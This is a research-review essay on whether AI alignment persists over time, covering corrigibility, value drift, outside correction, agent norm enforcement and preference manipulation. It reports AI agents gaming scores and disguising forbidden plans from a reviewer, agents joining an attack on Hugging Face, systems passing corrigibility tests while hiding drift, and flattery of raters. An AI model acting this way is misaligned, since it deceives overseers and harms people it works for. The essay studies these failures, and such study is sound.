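Corrigibility is the "singular" target because of goal preservation. Earlier proposals gave an agent a useful aim, such as curing cancer, and asked it to be corrigible as well, but that aim gives the agent a reason to avoid any correction that would interfere with it. Under CAST the agent's only aim is to empower its *principal*, the person or group in charge, to find and fix its flaws. An agent that is almost corrigible has no goal of its own to protect, so Harms expects it to help its makers bring it closer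 to full corrigibility. In this version of the view, people make most of the changes, and the agent helps by not resisting and by reporting what it notices.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, points out that under this plan the agent and its makers design the next version together. The agent refrains from "fixing" that version to suit itself only because its makers don't want it to. It therefore has an incentive to allow or encourage certain mistakes by its makers. To block this, CAST relies on the agent having a strict preference against manipulating the principal.

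Harms has since written about flaws in his own proposal. One is that "close" to corrigible can mean close in behaviour or close in the engineering work that remains. If no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, one that is very hard to push out of corrigible behaviour would be close in the first sense but might be very far in the second, because the last step would require a different kind of mind altogether. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had tested CAST.

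### Whose preferences the process reaches

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai asks whether the overseer's preferences are a good place to end up, even if Christiano's argument succeeds and the agent converges on them. If people can be wrong about what they value, the overseer may hold a distorted version of his own true values. He may give a current ideology too much weight or avoid arguments against his moral beliefs. He may also prefer advisers who tell him he is right, and a corrigible assistant that understands him perfectly will then do the same. He may also make innocent mistakes in new situations, such as deciding which modifications to his own mind are safe.

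Concluding that a corrigible AI is safe requires assuming that the overseer and the AI together will converge on the right values despite starting from distorted ones. But if human values have such a broad basin of attraction, an AI that tried to learn those values directly could also start with errors and still reach the right ones. Corrigibility would then lose much of its special advantage.

One reply in the discussion was that the basin is probably very thin in some directions and thick in others. Mistakes about particular values may be hard to undo, but good general habits of reasoning could correct themselves if a system that has them removes mistakes faster than it introduces new ones. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough to benefit from this. He estimated, generously by his own account, that three people worldwide were then working full-time on how AI risk bears on philosophical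 method or on people's preferences about their own preferences.

Another commenter defended corrigibility because it at least avoids locking in a wrong guess, whereas an AI that tries to learn the right values might lock in its best guess. Dai answered that an overseer with bad habits of moral thinking can lock in a wrong guess too, and that people might be able to inspect the values a learning system has inferred and notice the mistake.

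Dai's objection weakens the claim that corrigibility leads to good outcomes much more than the claim that it leads to lasting alignment. Second-order alignment, as defined here, requires a system to stay in line with people's preferences, which it can do even if those preferences are mistaken. Anyone who defines it by people's values instead also has to answer his objection.

### From value learning to any start close to alignment

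A *value learner* tries to act on human values without assuming it already knows what they are, and updates its beliefs about them as evidence comes in. If its initial beliefs aren't too badly wrong, this design should lead it to converge on human values. Bostrom discussed such designs in *Superintelligence*. Dearnaley argues that the design isn't necessary, because a capable enough agent that starts close enough to full alignment will work out for itself that it ought to learn human values, and will then do so.

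Dearnaley sets three requirements. The agent must be willing to change how it chooses between outcomes, and must remain willing after repeated changes. The changes must aim at what people want, so the agent must both know and care what they want. The changes must also make net progress without taking the agent out of the basin. Dearnaley regards meeting this last requirement as a large research project that draws on engineering and the human sciences, so the agent must be at least good enough to help with it.

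He then writes out in 23 steps the reasoning such an agent would have to accept. In outline, the agent knows that it is finite and that fallible people built it with immature methods, so its decision process is probably flawed. A constructed thing takes its purpose from its makers, and the makers would want it to choose as they would if they knew more and thought better. It should therefore replace its decision process with a better one. Since it can't rely on either the old process or the new one to judge between them, it has to do value learning, which means collecting evidence about which process is closer to what people want.

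Whether an agent is in the basin depends partly on how self-interested it is. An agent as self-interested as an evolved animal might follow the whole argument and reply that it doesn't mind being a mistake. An agent with only a little self-interest might decide that this self-interest is a flaw in how it was built and let people remove it. Somewhere between these levels is an unstable balance, and an agent with more self-interest than that moves away from alignment. Dearnaley warns that a model trained only on human writing would very likely have too much, since it would absorb human self-interest from the text. When he questioned GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, about the key steps of the argument, it reproduced most of them, and he guessed that it was close to the basin but perhaps not in it. That is weak evidence either way, because a model can know the argument without being motivated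 to act on it.

A commenter objected that the argument uses "purpose" in two senses: the reason somebody made a thing, and the objective it actually pursues. An agent might agree that its makers intended something else and not care. Dearnaley accepted this and agreed that the hard part is consistently getting a system that knows what it is for *and* acts accordingly. This is a large concession, because acting accordingly already requires the agent to care what people want, and most of the 23 steps only work out what such an agent would do. The steps may widen the basin for agents that already care, but they don't bring an agent that doesn't care into it.

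He has a better answer to the objection that perfect alignment may not exist. Suppose there are two slightly different ways of being fully aligned. An agent far from both can still move closer to both at once. It has to choose between them only when it is so close that moving toward one means moving away from the other.

Learning can also stop too early. In the problem of *fully updated deference*, a value learner accepts corrections because they carry information, so it has no reason to keep accepting them once it believes it has learned all they can teach. Gillen argues that such a system isn't corrigible in the sense that matters, because corrigibility was supposed to keep it correctable even if its designers made mistakes. Dearnaley replied under Gillen's essay that a good Bayesian, an agent that revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, can always change its mind. If it sees evidence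 with odds of a billion to one against its view, it should look for explanations it had missed.

How much a correction counts depends on what the agent believes about the people who give it. Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure that a household puts thrift first. If it considers each complaint five times as likely if that belief is wrong as if it is right, five independent complaints lower its confidence to about 24%. A second assistant starts out equally sure but has concluded that this household mostly complains when tired, so it considers each complaint only 1.1 times as likely if the belief is wrong. It needs 73 independent complaints to become less than half sure. Both assistants follow the rules of probability, but the second is nearly uncorrectable because of something else it learned, possibly by mistake.

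### Faults that testing cannot reach

In his main argument, Gillen reads the basin of attraction as an abstract picture of what engineers ordinarily do, which is to test a system, understand what went wrong and design a fix. Corrigibility is meant to keep the AI from interfering with this work. He expects this loop to remove every fault that testing reveals, but to stop making progress before it reaches the faults that matter most.

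His example is an entirely new kind of cargo ship. Its builders can test it as often as they like, but only on a lake, and they must promise a customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, and then the tests will stop turning up problems, although nobody has seen what rust and large waves do to the hull. The builders can still succeed if they have a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, because they can measure the strength of each part and estimate the stresses of a storm.

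For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, learned to avoid its habitual mistakes and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen lists ways these changes could reveal goals that nobody had noticed. A system might behave well out of habits it drops once it examines them. Or it might seek the approval of an imagined overseer, and stop once it knows enough to win every argument against him. Developers of current models have no equivalent of measuring a bolt. They can train a model on examples until a bad behaviour disappears, but they can't tell whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test.

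Gillen considers several replies. One is that every fault found and fixed still improves the odds. He agrees, but thinks the gains level off quickly once the visible faults are gone. Another is that developers could go through the change slowly, testing and correcting the system throughout. He answers that an AI that is better than humans at research could recognise a corrigibility test and pass it. Developers might also read the system's written reasoning to understand its behaviour. He expects this to help less than they hope, partly because a system may not think about an option until that option is available, so its reasoning wouldn't give a warning in time.

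The commenters found a weaker spot in the argument. One asked why a system couldn't run into a problem and report it while it still wants to. Gillen thought most changes of this kind happen too fast for that, since people usually reject an unwanted habit as soon as they notice it. Another commenter replied that people often take years to act on such a realisation, and that they tend to lose a religion in stages. Gillen accepted this as a decent comparison, likening developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, and agreed that this can sometimes work. Seth Herd, who was once more hopeful, now thinks there isn't much of a basin, though he expects some real help from systems that haven't yet discovered they are misaligned.

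The ship example makes a strong case that good test results don't reveal how wide a basin is. This fits the mathematics, where recovery from small errors is weak evidence of recovery from large ones. But the example doesn't show that the basin is narrow. Gillen considers failure nearly guaranteed on this path, but he bases that estimate on imagined designs that would pass every test and fail later, and he admits that a search for flaws can exaggerate the risk. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he and Harms both see superintelligent AI as an imminent threat of extinction. Harms still considers corrigibility the most plausible way to avoid it, while Gillen doubts that it would work on an early enough attempt.

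### How present values shape later training

The arguments so far mostly concern agents that reason about their own future. In 2022, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposed a mechanism that acts during training. His account uses *shard theory*, which describes a mind's values as "shards", learned influences on decisions that each become active in certain situations. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Turner says value drift occurs when this strengthening substantially changes the balance of power among the shards active in everyday life. This definition is broader than the one above because it includes changes for the better, as when somebody takes an anger management course.

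On this account, existing values affect which new values form. They influence what an agent does, and so what it gets rewarded for. They also influence how it understands the situation when the reward arrives. Turner imagines a villain who ties a man to a chair and stimulates his brain's reward circuits to make him an addict. If the man could convincingly imagine that he was saving a puppy, the reward would strengthen his kindness instead. A learner's brain never observes the outside world directly, so it can reinforce only the thoughts it was having.

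peligrietzer, in *peligrietzer's shortform*, describes a simpler protection. Somebody tries ketamine before studying mathematics and finds it rewarding. One reward creates only a weak new influence, while the same experience also shows him consequences that his stronger values oppose, and those values win the next decision. An agent can therefore explore fairly freely without elaborate reasoning about its own values. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) builds a training plan on a similar idea. Developers would instil a value early and keep it in place until the system is capable enough to manage its own drift.

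Some arithmetic shows how far this could go in a language model. Suppose a model has two possible responses to a request, an aligned one and a departing one, and gives the departing one with probability *p*. Reinforcement learning rewards only responses that the model actually produces. Under the simplest training rule, the log-odds of the departing response, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), change on average by

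η·*p*(1 − *p*)·Δ

per round, where Δ is the extra reward for departing and η is the step size. At *p* = 0.5 the middle factor is 0.25. At *p* = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so the push is some 250 times weaker. A model that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long to reach even odds as one that starts at 10%.

So an established disposition slows its own erosion, but only delays it if the reward keeps favouring the departure. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model that departs 99.9% of the time is just as slow to train back, and the mechanism again protects bad values as well as good ones. This protection disappears in supervised fine-tuning, where somebody else writes the responses and training pushes hardest on those to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

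Turner's own example of drift shows that existing values can also work against each other. Alice, an atheist, dates Rick, who is religious. Her wish to please him leads her to find respectable reasons for going to church, such as politeness or curiosity. She enjoys going, which strengthens a new religious influence, and she eventually converts, though no single decision looked like a decision to convert. One commenter doubted that part of a mind could hide a plan from the rest when all the parts draw on the same knowledge. Another suggested that a series of small choices, each consistent with all of Alice's values, would lead to the same result without a hidden plan.

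Another commenter argued that the puppy trick works only if the dangerous rewards are rare and predictable, because the agent has to detach its thoughts from reality each time one arrives. The commenter added that the trick doesn't prevent drift that comes from building successors or from gradual changes in the concepts an agent thinks with. Turner replied that one shouldn't want to prevent all drift, since a system with some good values could seek out situations that strengthen them. He later said the trick wasn't feasible for real people, though he thought an AI might manage it.

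### Telling self-maintenance from a quiet life

If an assistant's menus stay within budget for a year, it may tend to return to the budget when pushed away from it, or nothing may have pushed it away. To find out which, somebody would have to push it off budget and see whether it returns without being corrected.

Developers could make two copies of the assistant and train one until its menus go over budget by £20 a week. Both copies would then choose their own notes and training examples from the same mixed stock for several rounds, with nobody steering them towards thrift. If alignment maintains itself as Christiano describes, the overspending copy should pick material that reverses its training to overspend, and the difference between the two copies' spending should shrink. If the assistant merely preserves whatever goal it has, that copy should pick material that keeps its menus expensive.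 If the original assistant had only been lucky, there is no reason to expect either pattern.

The comparison needs one more copy that gets the same push but a random selection of notes and examples, because the full collection might itself favour cheap dinners. The test should also use pushes of several sizes, and none of the copies should be able to tell that it is being tested. The results would support the view if the assistant returned to its original spending when it chose its own material but stayed £20 over when the selection was random.

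## The view that alignment must be maintained from outside

The assistant in that test could stay £20 a week over budget, whatever material it is free to choose, and still be second-order aligned if somebody reliably noticed and corrected the overspending. Several researchers think lasting alignment will have to work this way, with people, institutions or other AI systems providing the feedback control that the system lacks.

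### Why many goals may not hold each other steady

Seth Herd accepted in 2023 that a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to keep its goals from changing. He thought this would work well for an agent whose values form one coherent whole. But people want many things, so a system that serves them will probably have to balance many learned goals. Herd also expected such systems to keep learning after release, and new knowledge can change how a system interprets a goal. An assistant that learned to keep dinners cheap might read about nutrition, decide that future medical bills are part of the cost of a meal, and start buying healthier but more expensive food, such as salmon. The balance between goals can shift too. Herd thought a system trained on several goals might even end up with only one after enough reflection and self-modification.

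Having several goals isn't enough to cause this. An agent that scores every dinner as 60% thrift and 40% taste has a single rule for ranking dinners, and it would defend that rule as Omohundro described. The difficulty comes when the system has no such weights, for instance if it puts thrift first whenever the user mentions rent and taste first whenever the user mentions guests. The habits that favour thrift and those that favour taste may each resist changes that would weaken them, but nothing protects the balance between the two.

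Herd found Turner's account of how established values shape later training a strong argument against sudden drift, but he didn't think it covered slow drift or the balance among several goals over years of learning. He considered people a hopeful example, because most who gain or lose a religion still want to help others. But human lives are short, and our stability may depend on continuing rewards, such as the pleasure of making somebody happy.

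In 2024 Herd added that he no longer expected anyone to solve this problem for complex values without superintelligent help. He expected developers to build systems that follow instructions instead. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he argued that developers of such systems don't have to specify human values precisely and permanently. They can also treat the system as a collaborator in keeping it aligned as it becomes more capable, and people remain able to notice and correct changes in its values. But competing people would each control a system capable of improving itself, which Herd called a different but severe problem. By *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he was less confident that the approach is easy and more confident that developers will use it.

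### Retraining without losing earlier alignment

For today's language models, the most direct form of outside correction is to collect new preferences and train again. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, survey ways to do this repeatedly without losing earlier alignment. They describe this *continual alignment* with a loss that each new round of training should make as small as possible:

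*L*(θ) = *L*_pref(θ) + λ*R*(π_θ, π_old) − γ*M*_old.

The first term, *L*_pref, measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits current preferences. The retention term, *R*, grows as the new policy π_θ moves away from earlier policies that developers had already found to be aligned, and λ sets its weight. The optional memory term, *M*_old, brings in stored records of past preferences, with weight γ. This term is subtracted, so training pushes it up. The formula doesn't show how *M*_old depends on θ, but it must depend on θ to affect training. It can be read as a score for how well the new model agrees with the retrieved preferences.

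A household's food budget shows what the terms do. Suppose the budget has fallen from £60 a week to £40, and let θ be what the assistant's menus cost. A simple loss with only the first two terms is

(θ − 40)² + λ(θ − θ_old)²,

where θ_old is the cost under the previous version. The loss is lowest at θ = (40 + λθ_old)/(1 + λ), so each retraining leaves a share λ/(1 + λ) of the gap. That share is the carry-over *a* from the earlier model of drift. With λ = 1 the first retraining brings the menus down to £50. With λ = 9 it brings them down only to £58, and they take 22 rounds to come within £2 of the new budget.

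A heavy retention term helps when the new data are bad. If the menus already cost £40 and a batch of careless ratings favours £80, retraining raises the price to £60 at λ = 1 but only to £44 at λ = 9. Developers can't choose a λ that protects against every bad batch and still lets the system adapt whenever people really change their minds, because the loss treats both kinds of data alike.

Memory helps when recent data leave something out. If nobody mentioned a child's nut allergy in this month's ratings, a stored record of it could still keep nuts off the menu. But the store may also contain ratings from when the household spent £60. If these add a term (θ − 60)² to the loss, with the same weight as the current preference, the menus settle at £50 however often developers retrain. Somebody has to decide which records still apply, keeping the allergy and discarding the old budget.

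Most existing methods help a model retain preferences it has already learned. COPR trains on new preferences while holding the model to targets from earlier stages, and CPPO reweights reinforcement learning to balance improvement against stability. LifeAlign consolidates recent preferences into a longer-term memory. LANCET traces a bad behaviour back to the training data that caused it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues distinguish *alignment forgetting*, in which a model loses good behaviour it once had, from *alignment conflict*, in which two current norms are incompatible. They find that most methods address only forgetting. They suggest handling conflict by storing safety rules in layers that later training leaves frozen, and learning what users find helpful in small add-on modules. This would protect the rules from a bad batch of ratings, but it would also prevent later training from correcting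 a badly written rule.

### Fixed limits and a controller to guard them

In August 2026, the researcher Beren Millidge published the proposal described earlier, to hold a small moral core fixed while everything else changes. He compares aligning an AI system to sending a rocket to Mars. However accurate the launch, small disturbances would push the rocket off course, so it needs sensors to measure each deviation and thrusters to correct it on the way. Millidge concedes that a rocket doesn't try to disable its sensors, as an AI system might, and that its engineers know where Mars is, whereas nobody knows which morality is best.

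His controller therefore acts only when the system approaches certain limits, rather than following a set course, like a guard at each of the two walls in the earlier model of drift. Within those limits, values can change. The limits include minimum rights for everyone who now counts morally, and a very high bar for any action that permanently closes off options. No single agent, however powerful, should be able to punish others outside a recognised legal channel. Every important update should leave a record of the evidence behind it, so that people can return to an earlier state if the update proves mistaken.

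Millidge also wants the controller to correct faster when errors persist and more slowly when they swing back and forth, which happens when developers correct too strongly based on old measurements. No evaluator should have complete authority over itself, because it could then approve its own mistakes.

Millidge objects to plans in which people align roughly human-level AI systems and then hand the remaining problems over to them. Such a plan resembles a proof by induction, with people aligning the first generation and each generation then aligning the next without their help. He thinks most of these plans include no feedback control and rely on the hope that a system, once aligned, will correct itself. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is about 60%. Millidge would rather keep people involved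 throughout and use AI to make them better overseers.

The odds would improve greatly if people could repair a failed handover. But Millidge's controller is not entirely outside the system, because the AI is supposed to run it and enforce the limits, including against itself. He wants to isolate the mechanism that updates the AI's values from the rest of the AI, and admits that this is hard to do. He also acknowledges that a core minimal enough for people with different moralities to accept might allow slow drift towards something they would all reject. The proposal is a design sketch, with no system or simulation to show whether the controller works.

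### Agents that enforce good conduct on one another

If people can't watch every agent, the agents might watch each other. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), Sylvain Chassang of Princeton University uses an economic model to study the extreme case, in which humans have no control. AI agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, and they must trade with each other to brew beer. Each agent decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the surviving farms take over the vacant land in proportion to their investment. New farms inherit their parents' principles. Beer sent to humans can't be invested, so principles that lead agents to give more beer spread more slowly.

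Chassang uses *evolutionary stability* to ask which principles last. A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its original mix after a few agents with different principles appear. A population that shares unconditionally isn't stable, because if generous farms give away half their beer, a selfish farm expands twice as fast as they do. If every farm were replaced each round, a selfish minority of 1% would become the majority in seven rounds.

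The generous farms could refuse to trade with any farm that doesn't share. Selfish farms would then find no partners, but a farm that shares and trades with anyone would do as well as its stricter neighbours. Such lenient farms could spread unnoticed and give selfish farms somebody to trade with. Refusing to trade with lenient farms leaves a similar problem, because nobody checks whether farms enforce the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules can unravel, starting with the highest-level rule. A rule that refers to itself avoids this. Under it, farms trade only with farms that share and also apply the same rule. A population of these "norm enforcers" drives out any small group of deviants, because the deviants can trade only among themselves.

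The protection fails if enough farms are selfish. When norm enforcers give away half their beer, the population returns to full enforcement only if less than a third of farms are selfish. Above that share, selfishness spreads to every farm.

Chassang next asks where a finite population spends its time when mutations keep occurring, and the result is very different. With ten farms that give away half their beer, and mutations equally likely in both directions, the share of time spent as norm enforcers falls to about 0.2% as mutations become very rare. In a larger population, the share is even smaller. Yet the collapse could take longer than any period that matters. By Chassang's formula, a single selfish mutant has about a 4 in a billion billion chance of taking over a population of 100 enforcers.

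His remedy is *pragmatic* enforcement. Pragmatic enforcers share beer and exclude others only when they are a large majority. The rest of the time they behave like selfish farms so that they survive. In the version with two types of farm, under certain conditions, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time as mutations become rare. The drawback is that the humans get nothing while the pragmatists are in the minority.

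Chassang also ran the economy with language models. Each run lasted 100 rounds and started with 100 farms that had identical written principles. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. In every round, 40 farms died, the agents revised their principles, and each farm had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch. He did ten runs for each starting set of principles.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer produced |
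|---|---|---|---|
| Share unconditionally | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Trade only with farms that share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Norm enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than farms that only required their partners to share, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers did best, but their written principles were milder than in the theory and required them to send humans 30% even when a partner made no commitment to share. Alignment still declined under all four sets of principles. Under the first three, the share going to humans averaged about 6% over the last twenty rounds.

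Few agents became openly selfish. The principles were also an agent's only memory, with room for ten entries, so notes about profitable seeds gradually displaced or weakened the promise to humans. Chassang attributes this partly to there being many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. He also chose high rates of death and mutation to limit the cost of running the simulation, so we can infer little from it about how fast real agents would drift.

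Enforcement of this kind requires agents to see each other's principles and to need each other's trade, and either condition may fail. A company may publish an assistant's principles without letting outsiders check that the assistant acts on them, and a few firms that produce everything themselves would have no trading partners who could exclude them.

Other agents can also be a bad influence. Chassang discusses the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents shared credentials and exploits on an improvised message board. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its peers were taking part and it should continue. Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused. Anthropic summarises a study which found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Interaction between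 agents can spread misconduct as well as punish it, depending on what the agents reward.

### Evidence that repair can work

Outside correction also depends on being able to fix a fault once someone finds it. The evidence on this is better. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported in *A3* that an automated agent, with little human help, reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

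Later that year, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the same on ten faults, including deception, power seeking and privacy violations (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It could see how other agents' methods had scored. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using test data, and a monitor read the code before each run.

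A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests per fault. The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so a rise from 60% to 90% scored three-quarters. The program combined these scores using the geometric mean, so a method got no credit if any test result stayed at or below its starting level. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

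According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the faults when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misconduct. But when the agents optimized for a single test, the improvement didn't generalise. A developer with only one measure of honesty might therefore teach the model little beyond how to pass that test.

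Twenty-eight human safety researchers, each given up to eight hours, also proposed methods for seven of the faults. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that people could choose what to measure and leave most of the search for methods to agents.

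They also tested whether a weaker model can repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is encouraging, but the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index. The early version had also already had some alignment training, and the 65% was measured with Petri, the tool Sonnet 5 was optimizing against.

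All of these experiments repaired faults that the models had at the start. None let an aligned model drift and then corrected it, even once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study shows that developers can effectively correct faults they can already measure, which is one part of what a feedback controller does.

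### What correction depends on

A controller can correct only the faults it can detect. Some faults have no test because they are new, or because they were so minor in weaker models that nobody measured them. Others are too rare to find reliably. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 conversations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also expect some harder faults to appear only during days of independent work. Each round of correction would then take much longer, and a system whose abilities improve quickly may have changed before the results arrive.

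Agents that do the repairs can also corrupt the test results. In the ten-fault study, a second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. If a test's random error has a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten identical runs will beat the true score by about three points on average. A few agents tried to disguise forbidden plans so that the reviewer would approve them. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but these agents weren't trying hard to hide. *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats *scheming*, in which a system deliberately hides its aims, and evaluation failures as central obstacles to relying on such agents.

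The overseer's standards also have to hold steady. Chen, Sun and colleagues warn that raters' standards can drift over repeated rounds of alignment, and that developers may no longer have usable tests from earlier rounds for comparison. If the standard drifts at random and the system follows it closely, both can end up far from where they began even though they agree closely on every test. Asking raters to judge a fixed set of old cases again would show whether their standards had changed, but not whether they had become careless or had changed their minds for good reasons.

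An overseer's standards can also be steady but serve only the overseer. Millidge notes that even dictators have always depended on officials and soldiers who could refuse, and that perfectly obedient AI would remove this check. A system could then stay aligned with its overseer's preferences indefinitely while everyone else lost the means to correct either the system or the overseer. Herd's competing overseers would at least limit each other, though perhaps by fighting. The case for outside correction therefore depends on institutions as much as on training methods, but much of the technical work doesn't address institutions.

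Overseers may also be less capable than the systems they oversee. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Such methods might let people use a series of AI overseers, but that brings back the handovers that worried Millidge, unless people can still check the results some other way.

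Finally, the system has to accept correction. For a model that developers can retrain at will, this mostly means letting them see its faults. A system that hides its drift, or behaves well only when it recognises a test, keeps them from seeing what to correct. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would want to stay corrigible, which would help if it holds. But Herd observed in 2023 that corrigibility is one more goal for an agent to balance against its others, and it could drift too.

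Frequent checks can restore a system's willingness to be corrected if it weakens gradually and the checks happen while the system still cooperates. More frequent checks won't help if that willingness disappears all at once and the system successfully hides the change. The system is then like the assistant in the earlier example that never returned.

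## The view that human preferences change along with the system

To correct a system, its developers or the system itself must compare its behaviour with what people want. This comparison is reliable only if the system hasn't changed what they want. Some researchers doubt that this holds for assistants that people use every day, because they think people have *influenceable preferences*, meaning preferences that the system's behaviour can change. If so, a system can match its users' preferences more closely by changing those preferences instead of its behaviour.

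Suppose an assistant's menus cost £80 a week, and the household would like to spend £60. The assistant never adapts, but the household gets used to eating well, and each round the amount it wants to spend moves 10% of the way towards £80. After 20 rounds, 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the original gap is left. A second assistant also starts at £80 but lowers the cost of its menus by 10% of the remaining gap each round, while the household still wants to spend £60.

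| Rounds | First assistant's menus | What its household wants | Second assistant's menus | What its household wants | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £80 | £60 | £80 | £60 | £20 |
| 10 | £80 | £73.03 | £66.97 | £60 | £6.97 |
| 20 | £80 | £77.57 | £62.43 | £60 | £2.43 |

Someone who measured only the gap would conclude that both assistants had learned to serve their households. In general, if the system closes a share *k* of the gap each round and the people close a share *m*, the gap is multiplied by 1 − *k* − *m* each round. Measuring the gap therefore gives an estimate of *k* + *m*, but not of *k* or *m* separately.

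The gap can stay small while both sides move a long way. Suppose an assistant's menus start at £60, which is what the household wants to spend, and the assistant then raises their cost by £1 a round. If the household closes 10% of the gap each round, it will never be more than £10 behind. After 100 rounds the menus cost £160, and the household wants to spend £150. This is the lag behind a moving target described earlier, except that here the people are following the system.

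Second-order alignment requires a system to stay in line with people's preferences, but when those preferences change, this could mean the old ones or the new ones. Which ones should count depends on why they changed, as with the household that gave up meat. Recording an assistant's menus and its household's wishes separately would show which of the two changed. Finding out why the wishes changed would also require looking at similar households that used a different assistant or none.

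### Which preferences should count

Micah Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. It consists of possible states of the world, possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function that scores every step. They add a set of cognitive states θ that the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as beliefs and emotions, and each has its own reward function *R*_θ. An action can change both the world and θ.

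Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob doesn't want the system to do this, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If the system does it anyway, he becomes one and wants the exposure to continue.

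Any objective for the system has to specify which of Bob's preferences it uses to score each step. If it uses the preferences he has at the time, exposing him scores −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one. If leaving him alone scores zero, converting him is then worthwhile as long as there are at least three steps. If the objective uses his *final* preferences for every step, a single step is enough, because he already approves by the end of it.

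Judging the system by Bob's *initial* preferences means it can't improve its score by changing them. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will convert him back. Collecting his preferences again from time to time might not help, because he would ask to stay as he is.

Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for influencing that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will dislike it and score every day of it at −10. A system that serves his initial ambition will still push him into poetry and keep him there.

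Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these three.

| Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's current ones | Converting Bob pays if the system plans far enough ahead |
| The final ones | Converting Bob pays even in one step |
| The initial ones | Bob stays locked into his starting view, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on their natural development, and still pushes Derek |
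| The current ones, with any influence ruled out | Doing nothing is often the only policy left |
| The current ones, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence works at once, and the system is less capable |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice, and the system may still change the person in order to satisfy it |
| All of them, each compared with doing nothing | Doing nothing is often the only policy left |

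The last objective is their own proposal. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The chosen policy must also be one that can't be improved for one of these reward functions without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, but it also blocks much of the influence people would welcome. If a household that loves beef would rather hear nothing about farming, the assistant has to stay silent, even if the household would later be glad to have heard about it.

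Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it will still choose clickbait, which attracts attention immediately and loses trust later. A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss, but also for the later rewards of changing what people want. For a simple class of problems in which the change is irreversible, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always favour changing the person if it can earn a higher long-run average score afterwards.

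These objectives roughly match methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks score each step by the user's current preferences. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles the final-preference objective, because people rate a response after it has had its effect on them. A model can therefore do well by flattering its raters, a fault that became widely known in 2025 through OpenAI's GPT-4o. The resemblance is loose because the raters are often not the people who will use the assistant for months, so the training data contain little about how a user's preferences change over that time.

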